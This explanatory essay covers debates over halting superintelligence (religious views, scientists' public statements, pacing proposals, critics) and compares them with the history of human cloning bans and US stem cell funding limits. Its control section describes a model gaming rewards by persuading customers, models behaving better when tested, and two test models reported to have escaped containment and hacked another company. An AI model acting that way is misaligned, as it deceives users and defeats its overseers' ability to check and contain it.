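Some religious people think that refusing to use AI would be the greater mistake. In 2024 a speaker allied with Gloo told Christianity Today that believers have "a moral imperative" to learn how to use AI for good, though he would be very skeptical of its advice on spiritual matters. Levenstrong (2026), a parish priest, makes a more modest case in *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?* He argues only that some uses are faithful under some conditions, which is enough to answer anyone who says that no minister may use AI. He is not trying to persuade reluctant colleagues to use it.

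Refusal may also be easier for people with more resources. In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, DeLashmutt (2026) considers the fears common in North America and Europe justified, but argues that resistance can be a luxury, as institutions with fewer inherited resources show. A seminary with few books and too many students for its staff might lose far more by banning chatbots than one with a large library and plenty of teachers.

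This is a good argument for letting poor institutions use existing AI. It is harder to extend to superintelligence, because a ban on building superintelligence would leave today's chatbots available in Manila. The poor might have the most to gain if a superintelligence cured diseases and made goods cheap, and in Bostrom's model the best wait is shorter for them. But people in Manila would face the same risk of extinction as people in California, and they have even less influence over the companies that would be creating that risk.

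## Why do some scientists want to stop or slow the work?

Religious bodies have mostly advised people on how to use AI. The scientists who want to stop or slow its development are more worried about whether anyone will be able to control it. Many of them work on AI themselves, and some run companies trying to build superintelligence.

### The problem of control

Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well on many examples. This works very well, but even the people who train a system often can't say why it behaves as it does. They have to guess how it will behave in situations they haven't tested.

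Suppose a company rewards a model whenever customers report that it has solved their problems. The model could learn to solve the problems or to persuade customers that it has. Either would earn the reward, so the company would have to check the work to find out which the model had learned. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave better in tests than outside them.

People can still check much of what today's models do, but they would find it far harder to check a system more capable than themselves. They could ask a second AI to check the first, but this would help very little if both were copies of the same model. According to Hardin, leading AI experts warn that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

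In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's internal system (ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a UN-backed scientific panel cited the hack when it warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

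The escape shows that developers can lose control of models well short of superintelligence. It does not show that the models wanted power, since a model may break out of a test merely because that helps it finish a task. But even with a motive that trivial, a far more capable model could do far more damage.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Developers usually discover a model's flaws by studying it after building it. Suppose they need six months to find and fix the dangerous flaws, and each new generation of models takes a year to develop. They can then finish before the next generation arrives. If AI took over the research and cut development to two months, three more generations would arrive within those six months, and a flawed model might have helped design all of them.

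*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This would be the first step in the intelligence explosion that Good predicted in 1965. The signatories don't claim to know how much this automation would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

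AI could speed up safety research as well as AI development. If it sped up both equally, safety researchers might keep pace, but they would be relying on the models they were supposed to be checking. Legislatures and courts would still work at their usual speed.

### Four public statements

AI scientists have signed four prominent statements since 2023. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction.

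| Statement | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman | Governments held a summit on AI safety that November |
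| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 71,390 people by late July 2026 | Companies kept working towards superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,386 employees of AI companies by mid-September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but President Trump rejected a slowdown |

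The pause letter made the most specific demand, so its failure was the easiest to see. No company wanted to stop while its rivals carried on, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, within months of signing it.

The extinction statement was a single sentence that ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says the sentence was meant to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, which can be hard to do. The sentence didn't commit signatories to any action, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting regulations that would hold back smaller rivals. That might explain why executives signed, but most signatories were academics with no products to protect.

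The *Statement on Superintelligence* attracted a much wider range of people. Besides Bengio, Hinton and Russell, the signatories include the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters, though Trump's science adviser had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures soon after the launch on 22 October 2025. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so growth was fairly slow.

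Princes and pastors have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligence, so their signatures add little to the scientific case. The signatures are more relevant to the demand for public consent.

### Two conditions and a disputed word

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. These conditions address objections about risk and consent, respectively. Because both must be met, either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in force.

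The words "will be done" make the safety condition stricter than it first appears, because scientists would have to expect the builders to use a safe method, not just have proof that one exists. Disagreement among scientists would keep the prohibition in place, which is sensible if a mistake could kill everyone. But people who want to build superintelligence could fairly ask how many scientists would have to disagree for the prohibition to continue.

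The signatories say the prohibition should last at least until both conditions are met, but they don't promise to accept superintelligence after that. Moore, who called creating superintelligent machines immoral, could therefore sign without giving up that view.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would in practice ban the development of superintelligence until somebody devised a test that a company could pass. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and the best defense of his remark is a comparison with medicines. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, but nobody calls this a ban on new drugs. However, a drug company can develop a drug before it has permission to sell it, and it knows roughly which trials it has to run and who will judge them. The *Statement* would prohibit development itself, and it doesn't specify a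 test or who would judge the results.

The ban's exact scope is also unclear because the statement's introduction refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a stricter definition than the one in Hardin's release.

The Center for AI Safety reported that the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. This is a reasonable defence of a short public statement. The treaty proposal published a month later supplied many of the missing details, though work on it had presumably begun before the statement came out.

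### A request from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less than the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) stresses that *Pacing the Frontier* is not a call to stop. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development later if needed, and they set no condition about public support. Someone can sign it and keep building superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, signed after the launch.

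Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. They say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that no single participant is willing to stop. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

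In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. His claim is hard to reconcile with the escape at OpenAI, because OpenAI had the same responsibility, incentive and ability.

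Trump sided with those who opposed a slowdown. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) quotes him: "Whoever wins AI, wins."

### How much slower?

The length of a slowdown matters more than agreement on the word. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change that chance by how they build it. It proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days, as an experiment.

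Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these waits would achieve. The estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) are medians, with a lot of uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
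| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delays are short partly because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

Olle Häggström, who compared Altman to a reckless taxi driver, had already likened Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to about 50. Häggström wants the driver to stop. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI to the critical level, so a delay of fourteen days for each would add up to 84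 days.

Stopping makes sense if developers can't tell when the work is becoming dangerous, but Amodei thinks careful developers can learn to tell as they go. He writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. If they need many years, a pause of a few months is far too short, and the United States' lead over China is too small for it to wait much longer safely without an agreement between them.

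### Scientists who reject the premise

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, thinks the discussion starts from the wrong idea. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says it does harm when it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He also describes many of the young people at AI companies who worry about extinction as naive and lacking engineering experience.

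Jordan is right that "superintelligence" is a vague term, as the competing definitions show, but lawmakers could restrict particular abilities, such as improving AI without human supervision, without defining it. His description of the people who are worried may fit some junior employees, but it doesn't fit the chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026, in Korean) reports the reasons he gave in Seoul in October 2026. LeCun said today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated. He expects AI to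 improve gradually in many separate fields, so that no superhuman system suddenly appears.

The results of 2026 have weakened this argument. Mathematics and software are important exceptions, because they make up most of AI research. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describes AI performing superhuman feats of software engineering and making breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics. A system with those skills could help build its successor even if it understood little about the physical world. LeCun may still be right that such understanding requires a new kind of AI, which his company, AMI Labs, is trying to develop. That would limit what current methods could achieve, but automated researchers might find the new method sooner than people would.

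LeCun also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. But engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes and correcting their designs. The same approach works for AI as long as people survive each failure and can still switch the system off. The scientists worried about superintelligence doubt that these conditions would hold.

### AI as a normal technology

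The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in more detail against drastic measures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect a similar lag between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it does in hospitals or banks. That would give people time to adapt, and they could keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading.

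This argument held up better in 2026 than the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know. A model that proves theorems still can't change how a hospital works until the hospital adopts it. But AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI research from speeding up. The escape at OpenAI also showed that a model can affect another company that never agreed to use it.

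### Is a ban unenforceable or dangerous?

Some people who accept that AI could be dangerous still think a ban would be worse. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that banning AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

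The amount of surveillance a ban would need depends largely on how much computing power dangerous training requires. As long as it requires enormous data centres, governments could inspect those and leave other computers alone. If better methods let people do the same training with far less equipment, inspectors would have to watch many more people, and Hodak's warning would become more realistic. The progress of 2026 has not weakened his argument and may have strengthened it, because AI that is good at research could help find those methods.

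A badly designed slowdown could also increase the danger, as Bostrom warned. Sutskever supports pacing, but when he signed, he wrote that it works only if countries do it together and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Lifland accepts part of this objection. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

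## What did the objections to human cloning achieve?

Nobody has yet tried to enforce a ban on superintelligence, so arguments over whether one would work rely on comparisons. Human cloning is an encouraging comparison for people who object to superintelligence. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, religious leaders, politicians and most scientists said that nobody should clone a human being. Almost thirty years later nobody has succeeded, as Lin (2026) notes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*. But the reasons may have had little to do with the objections.

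### One technique, two purposes

To clone an animal, scientists take an egg and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA. They replace it with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy, usually using a jolt of electricity. If this works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. The technique is called nuclear transfer.

After five or six days, the embryo is a hollow ball of cells. In reproductive cloning, scientists would put it into a womb, hoping for a birth. In research cloning, they study it or take it apart for its stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. The two procedures are identical until that point, and this caused most of the political trouble.

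### Dolly and the first commission

President Clinton reacted to Dolly within days. He asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice, barred federal money for cloning human beings, and urged private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium, according to *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a New Atlantis report by opponents of all human cloning. The funding bar was largely symbolic, because Congress had already forbidden federal spending on creating embryos for research. A columnist complained in MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* that the moratorium "stops nothing", since nobody was known to be trying to clone a person, but conceded that Clinton might have been heading off more panicky legislation.

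The commission heard from Christian, Jewish and Muslim scholars, who did not all agree. Its members could agree only about safety. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts, and the same method in humans would risk repeated miscarriages and severely disabled children. Critics accused the commission of avoiding the moral questions. Steinbock (2006), in *Reproductive Cloning*, replies that its members considered those questions but could not settle them in the 90 days Clinton gave them.

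The commission therefore based its call for a ban on a risk objection, although many of the people demanding a ban had an intrinsic objection. It recommended that the ban expire after three to five years so that the country could reconsider the question.

Congress did not pass the law. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in a letter that anyone wanting to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. The New Atlantis reports that the agency took no further action on the letter. But the law professor Henry Greely recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that the FDA later stopped a laboratory in West Virginia where a religious group was hoping to clone a person.

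### The split over cloned embryos

In November 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had obtained stem cells from human embryos. Scientists began to hope they could clone a patient's own cells, take stem cells from the cloned embryo and grow tissue that the patient's body would not reject. This gave research cloning a medical purpose, but opponents of abortion now had a strong reason to fight it, because scientists would be creating embryos in order to destroy them.

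Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning, but members disagreed about what else to ban. Republicans mostly supported bills against creating any cloned human embryo, while Democrats mostly supported bills that allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but not to put them into a womb. Opponents called the latter "clone-and-kill" bills, because a scientist who obeyed such a law could only freeze or destroy the embryo.

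The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001, and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. One congressman had proposed a compromise in 2001 that would have banned cloning an embryo with the intention of implanting it, and would have allowed scientists to destroy other cloned embryos without requiring them to. That bill also failed. Almost all legislators opposed reproductive cloning, but the United States still has no federal ban on it because enough of them preferred having no law to accepting the other side's.

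President George W. Bush replaced Clinton's commission with the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, who had already argued that repugnance was evidence against cloning. The council reported in July 2002. All its members opposed reproductive cloning, and their reasons included the child's identity, confused family relations and the manufacture of children, as well as safety.

The members divided over research cloning much as Congress had. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium on it, and seven wanted to let it proceed while the government drafted regulations (Walen 2002, *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*). Of the ten, seven thought the country should eventually ban research cloning, and the other three wanted more time for evidence and debate. A moratorium therefore won a majority, which a permanent ban would not have done.

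The President's Council on Bioethics acknowledged that someone could think reproductive cloning wrong and still not want the state to have more police power over reproduction. In Congress, however, the main obstacle to a ban was disagreement about embryos. Clinton's commission had recommended a ban on cloned babies on safety grounds, and Bush's council recommended one on both safety and moral grounds, but Congress never passed it.

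### Capron's forecast

Alexander Capron, a law professor who had served on Clinton's commission, thought a ban on cloned babies would not work by itself. In *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning* (Capron, 2002), he argued that the government also had to halt the creation of cloned embryos for a few years.

His main reason was practical. Making a healthy cloned embryo is very hard, but any competent fertility clinic can put an embryo into a womb. The people openly trying to clone babies probably lacked the skill to make the embryos, but they could steal them from a research laboratory or get them with the help of someone inside. American fertility clinics had already misused patients' embryos. Capron compared research cloning to the sale of guns, which governments control even though murder is already illegal. The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, a Christian organisation, quotes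 Kass on the same danger: once cloned embryos exist, "who can strictly control where they go?"

Capron also doubted that courts could enforce the ban once an embryo existed. A woman who had let scientists clone her cells for research might change her mind and claim a constitutional right to carry the embryo. He hoped most judges would reject her claim, but he found no precedent that guaranteed it. If she became pregnant first, no court would order an abortion.

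He proposed a moratorium of three to seven years, which he hoped both parties could accept. Opponents of abortion would get a halt to all human cloning, and supporters of research would know the halt was temporary. He did not think patients would lose much, because scientists still had years of basic work to do on stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Michael West, who ran a company that was trying to clone human embryos, had told a Senate committee that a ban would lead to 3,000 deaths a day. West's figure depended on treatments being almost ready, but scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013.

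The MIT Technology Review columnist had drawn the opposite lesson from the scandals at fertility clinics, arguing that a government that wants to control cloning should fund some of the research so that it can watch what scientists do. The American government had refused to pay for research on test-tube babies, so the work moved into private clinics that nobody supervised, and some of them stole eggs and embryos.

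Capron predicted that letting any laboratory clone human embryos would lead to cloned babies or at least "serious attempts to create them". Congress never imposed his moratorium, and several laboratories cloned human embryos, but nobody is known to have used one to start a pregnancy. His forecast has not been tested very severely, though, because few laboratories ever did this work and their embryos were of poor quality for most of the period. He correctly expected that Congress would not pass a ban on reproductive cloning alone.

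### Treaties and national laws

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international ban on human cloning in 1998. Its protocol forbids any attempt to create a person who is genetically identical to someone else, living or dead. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and only 23 of the 47 members had done so when *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) was published.

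In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations (UN) for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 national science academies supported such a ban, provided that research cloning stayed legal. The United States and the Vatican refused to accept a treaty that covered only reproductive cloning. The American delegate called cloning embryos for destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity", according to *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, an article from C-Fam, a group that campaigns against abortion. Countries that wanted to do research cloning would not sign a broader treaty.

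After four years the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. On 8 March 2005, 84 countries voted for it, 34 against, and 37 abstained. It asks governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that a diplomat admitted the text was intentionally ambiguous. A government that allows research cloning can claim to comply because it respects human dignity, while C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* celebrated a "historic pro-life victory".

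UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, considered a treaty again from 2008 to 2011. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, describes Germany and Brazil defending the existing arrangements in 2010. One of UNESCO's experts asked why they now thought a treaty was premature, when in 2001 they had thought it was timely. UNESCO's members became more supportive of a ban in 2015, but this had led to no practical progress when Langlois was writing.

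Individual governments made more progress because each could settle the dispute over embryos for itself. Britain allowed research cloning under licence and banned reproductive cloning, while Germany, Italy and Canada banned both. Among American states, Michigan banned all human cloning in 1998, and California banned only reproductive cloning.

The highest available count of countries that prohibit reproductive cloning is about 60, in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*. The true number is uncertain, because the same organisation's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46 and neither page is dated. Even 60 is less than a third of the world's countries, although some of the others regulate cloning less directly, as the United States does through the FDA. Many of the bans mention only nuclear transfer, so a scientist who copied a person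 another way might not be breaking the law. Canada avoided this problem by forbidding anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique".

### Frauds, embryos and monkeys

The first people to announce they would clone a human being were mostly outsiders. Richard Seed, a physicist, made headlines with his plans but seems not to have acted on them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed aliens had instructed them to clone people, founded a company, Clonaid. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It would not let anyone else test the children, and few people believed its claims.

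Hwang Woo-suk, a respected South Korean scientist, then did more damage. In 2004 and 2005 he reported that he had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them, some of which matched particular patients. Investigators soon found that he had faked the evidence. His stem cells came from eggs that had begun to divide without fertilisation or cloning. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A skeptical view of the still far-fetched idea of human cloning* (2025), he had also coerced young women on his team into providing eggs and embezzled research funds. He later cloned dogs for a living. His results had fooled the journal *Science*, so a claim to have cloned a baby would need independent DNA tests to be credible.

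In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues in Oregon produced stem cells from cloned human embryos, as Hwang had claimed to do, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov had practised on more than 15,000 monkey eggs. He did not try to start a human pregnancy. The New Atlantis complained that his success, unlike Dolly's birth, led to almost no public debate.

In January 2018, a Chinese team announced that it had cloned long-tailed macaques, the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly. Rhesus monkeys were harder to clone. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first rhesus clone to survive.

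More recent proposals are about spare bodies rather than babies. In March 2025 *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, by Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, discussed using stem cells to grow human bodies that could never be conscious, as a source of organs. A year later the Californian company R3 Bio said it was raising money to create brainless monkey "organ sacks". An MIT Technology Review investigation, recounted in Futurism's *Meat Space*, found that the founders also hoped to create brainless human clones. R3 Bio categorically denied this, according to Silicon Canals. In August 2026 Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* pointed to a company statement that did not address whether the coverage was accurate. There is no evidence that R3 Bio has created such a body.

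### Why there are no human clones

In 2007 a United Nations University report warned that countries had to ban reproductive cloning or prepare to protect clones from abuse. Brendan Tobin, one of its authors, said that without a ban it was "just a matter of time" before clones were born, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Countries did not agree on a worldwide ban, and no clones are known to have been born. Greely finds it even more surprising that people stopped announcing plans to make them, which he calls "a real mystery".

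Law can't be the only explanation, though it is the most obvious one. Most countries have no explicit ban, and a determined cloner could move to one of them. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after the FDA stopped its work in West Virginia. Greely also notes that the laws had changed little since the early 2000s, when people were still announcing their plans, so new laws can't explain why they stopped. Fear of punishment may still have deterred some scientists with careers to lose. Greely thinks the prison sentence that He Jiankui received for editing embryos may have discouraged others, but opposition from most of his profession had not stopped He Jiankui himself.

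The difficulty of cloning explains much more. Before 2013 nobody had shown that they could reliably grow a cloned human embryo to the stage at which it yields stem cells, so biology is probably enough to account for the first sixteen years. Even with good embryos, most attempts in animals fail:

| Animals | Cloned embryos for transfer | Live births | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, cows, goats, pigs and mice, to September 2001 | 9,391 | 267 | Capron |
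| Long-tailed macaques, reported in 2018 | About 80 | 2 | Greely |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method, reported in 2024 | 484 | 1, which died within a day | Liao and colleagues |
| Rhesus monkeys, new method, reported in 2024 | 11 | 1 | Liao and colleagues |

Researchers transferred the 484 rhesus embryos to 96 surrogate mothers. With similar results in humans, a cloning attempt would need dozens of women. Most would never become pregnant or would miscarry, and the attempt might still end with a dead baby. Recruiting so many women or keeping the attempt secret would be very hard. The new method looks better, but the evidence is a single surviving monkey. It also requires putting the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of an ordinary one, so each attempt in humans would use up a normal embryo. According to Futurism, scientists have cloned primates only from fetal cells, so anyone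 trying to clone an adult would be attempting something that has not worked even in monkeys.

These obstacles may not last. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) lists 56 species and subspecies that scientists have cloned, and reports that researchers have raised the success rate above 23% in both mice and cattle. Clones of domestic animals that survive the first weeks usually have a normal lifespan. But researchers achieved this through repeated experiments on animals, and few people would allow such experiments on women and babies. Ethical objections therefore help to preserve the biological obstacles, because they prevent the experiments that might make human cloning safer.

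Demand for cloned babies also seems weak. Infertile couples badly wanted fertility treatment, but Capron thought that very few people would ever need cloning to have a genetically related child. A clone would not bring back a dead child or let a rich man live on, but Greely doubts that the public understands this, and there are still grieving parents and billionaires who want to live forever. Enough people buy cloned pets, livestock and polo ponies to keep companies in business. Weak demand is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a human cloning industry, but a less convincing one for the lack of even a single clone, since one obsessed billionaire could pay for an attempt.

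Demand for research cloning fell because scientists found another way to make similar cells. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and an American team did the same with human cells. The method needs no eggs or embryos and is far simpler than cloning. It does not help someone who wants a cloned baby, but it gave many scientists a reason to leave the field. That limited how many people knew how to clone a human embryo and how many cloned embryos could be misused. Greely suggests that gene editing also drew attention away from cloning, because it offered the chance to improve on a person rather than merely copy one.

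Moral disgust did not deter Seed, Zavos or the Raëlians, who announced plans to clone a baby when public outrage was at its height. It may have influenced capable scientists more, partly through self-interest. In 2001 Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch argued in *Science* against cloning humans, warning that public reaction to failed attempts could hinder stem cell research. Steinbock thinks that supporters of research cloning rejected reproductive cloning so vehemently partly to protect their own work. Skilled scientists therefore had good reasons not to help the people who most wanted to clone a baby, who lacked the skill to do it themselves.

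No single explanation accounts for why no one is known to have cloned a person since 2013. A scientist able to clone a human embryo would have to risk their career, and perhaps prison, on an experiment that would probably fail and that few people wanted. The objections made trying riskier, but they might not have been enough to prevent it if cloning had been easy or if millions of people had wanted it.

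## What did such objections do to biologists and their funding?

Hardly any capable scientist wanted to clone a baby, so it is difficult to measure what the objections to cloning prevented. But many scientists wanted to work with human embryonic stem cells. When the American government refused on moral grounds to fund some of that work, researchers could measure the effect by comparing the field with others and counting papers, job offers and abandoned projects.

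### The limits on federal money

As with research cloning, people objected to destroying embryos for their stem cells. Those who believe an embryo is a human being with inviolable rights reject this however many patients it might help. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* calls this a "sanctity of life" ethic and contrasts it with a "quality of life" ethic, which holds that it would be wrong not to pursue research that might relieve suffering.

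Congress acted on the first view before anyone had isolated the human cells. Every year since fiscal 1996, it has attached a rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to the health department's funding, as Levine (2006) explains in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*. The rider forbids the department to pay for creating embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. The department includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most basic biomedical research at American universities. But the rider doesn't make the research illegal, and James Thomson's team in Wisconsin isolated the cells in 1998 with money from a company, Geron.

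Once isolated, the cells multiply in the laboratory as a "line", which other scientists can use without destroying another embryo. The Clinton administration's lawyers decided that the cells were not embryos, so the NIH could fund research on lines that someone else had paid to create. The NIH invited applications in August 2000. In April 2001 it cancelled its first meeting to review them, because the new president, George W. Bush, was reconsidering the policy.

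Bush announced his policy on embryonic stem cell research on 9 August 2001. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes him as saying that the issue raised "fundamental questions about the beginnings of life and the ends of science". He allowed federal money for research on stem cell lines that already existed, where "the life or death decision has already been made", but not for creating or studying new ones. The cut-off date was the day of the speech, so destroying more embryos could not earn anyone a federal grant. Private donors and state governments could still pay for research on new lines.

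Bush said that more than sixty stem cell lines would qualify for federal funding, but five years later only 21 did. Scientists had grown them on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine, and some developed serious abnormalities as they aged. Anyone who wanted to study newer lines had to keep that work apart from everything the government paid for, which meant raising private money and having a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his "effort in this field".

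Even so, Bush was the first president to fund this research. The Clinton administration had invited applications but made no grants. Bush's policy was therefore a restriction compared with what scientists had been expecting, but not compared with what they had before. In 2005 the government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million for all stem cell research. According to *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Bush twice vetoed bills to overturn the policy. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, but the Dickey-Wicker Amendment stayed in force.

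### How much research was lost?

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have produced without the 2001 policy. They counted the papers published up to 2007 that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they did the same with papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but hardly anyone objected to it on moral grounds.

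The comparison helps to separate the effect of the policy from the general spread of science to other countries. In simplified form, the estimate is

(US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cell citations) / (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference citations)

Furman and his co-authors found that American output was about 51% below the level expected without the policy in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero. They put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40%.

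Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy can't have caused much of that year's drop. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists, but that too had little time to affect papers published in 2001. Citations are an imperfect measure of research on the cells, because a scientist can cite an important paper without working on its subject.

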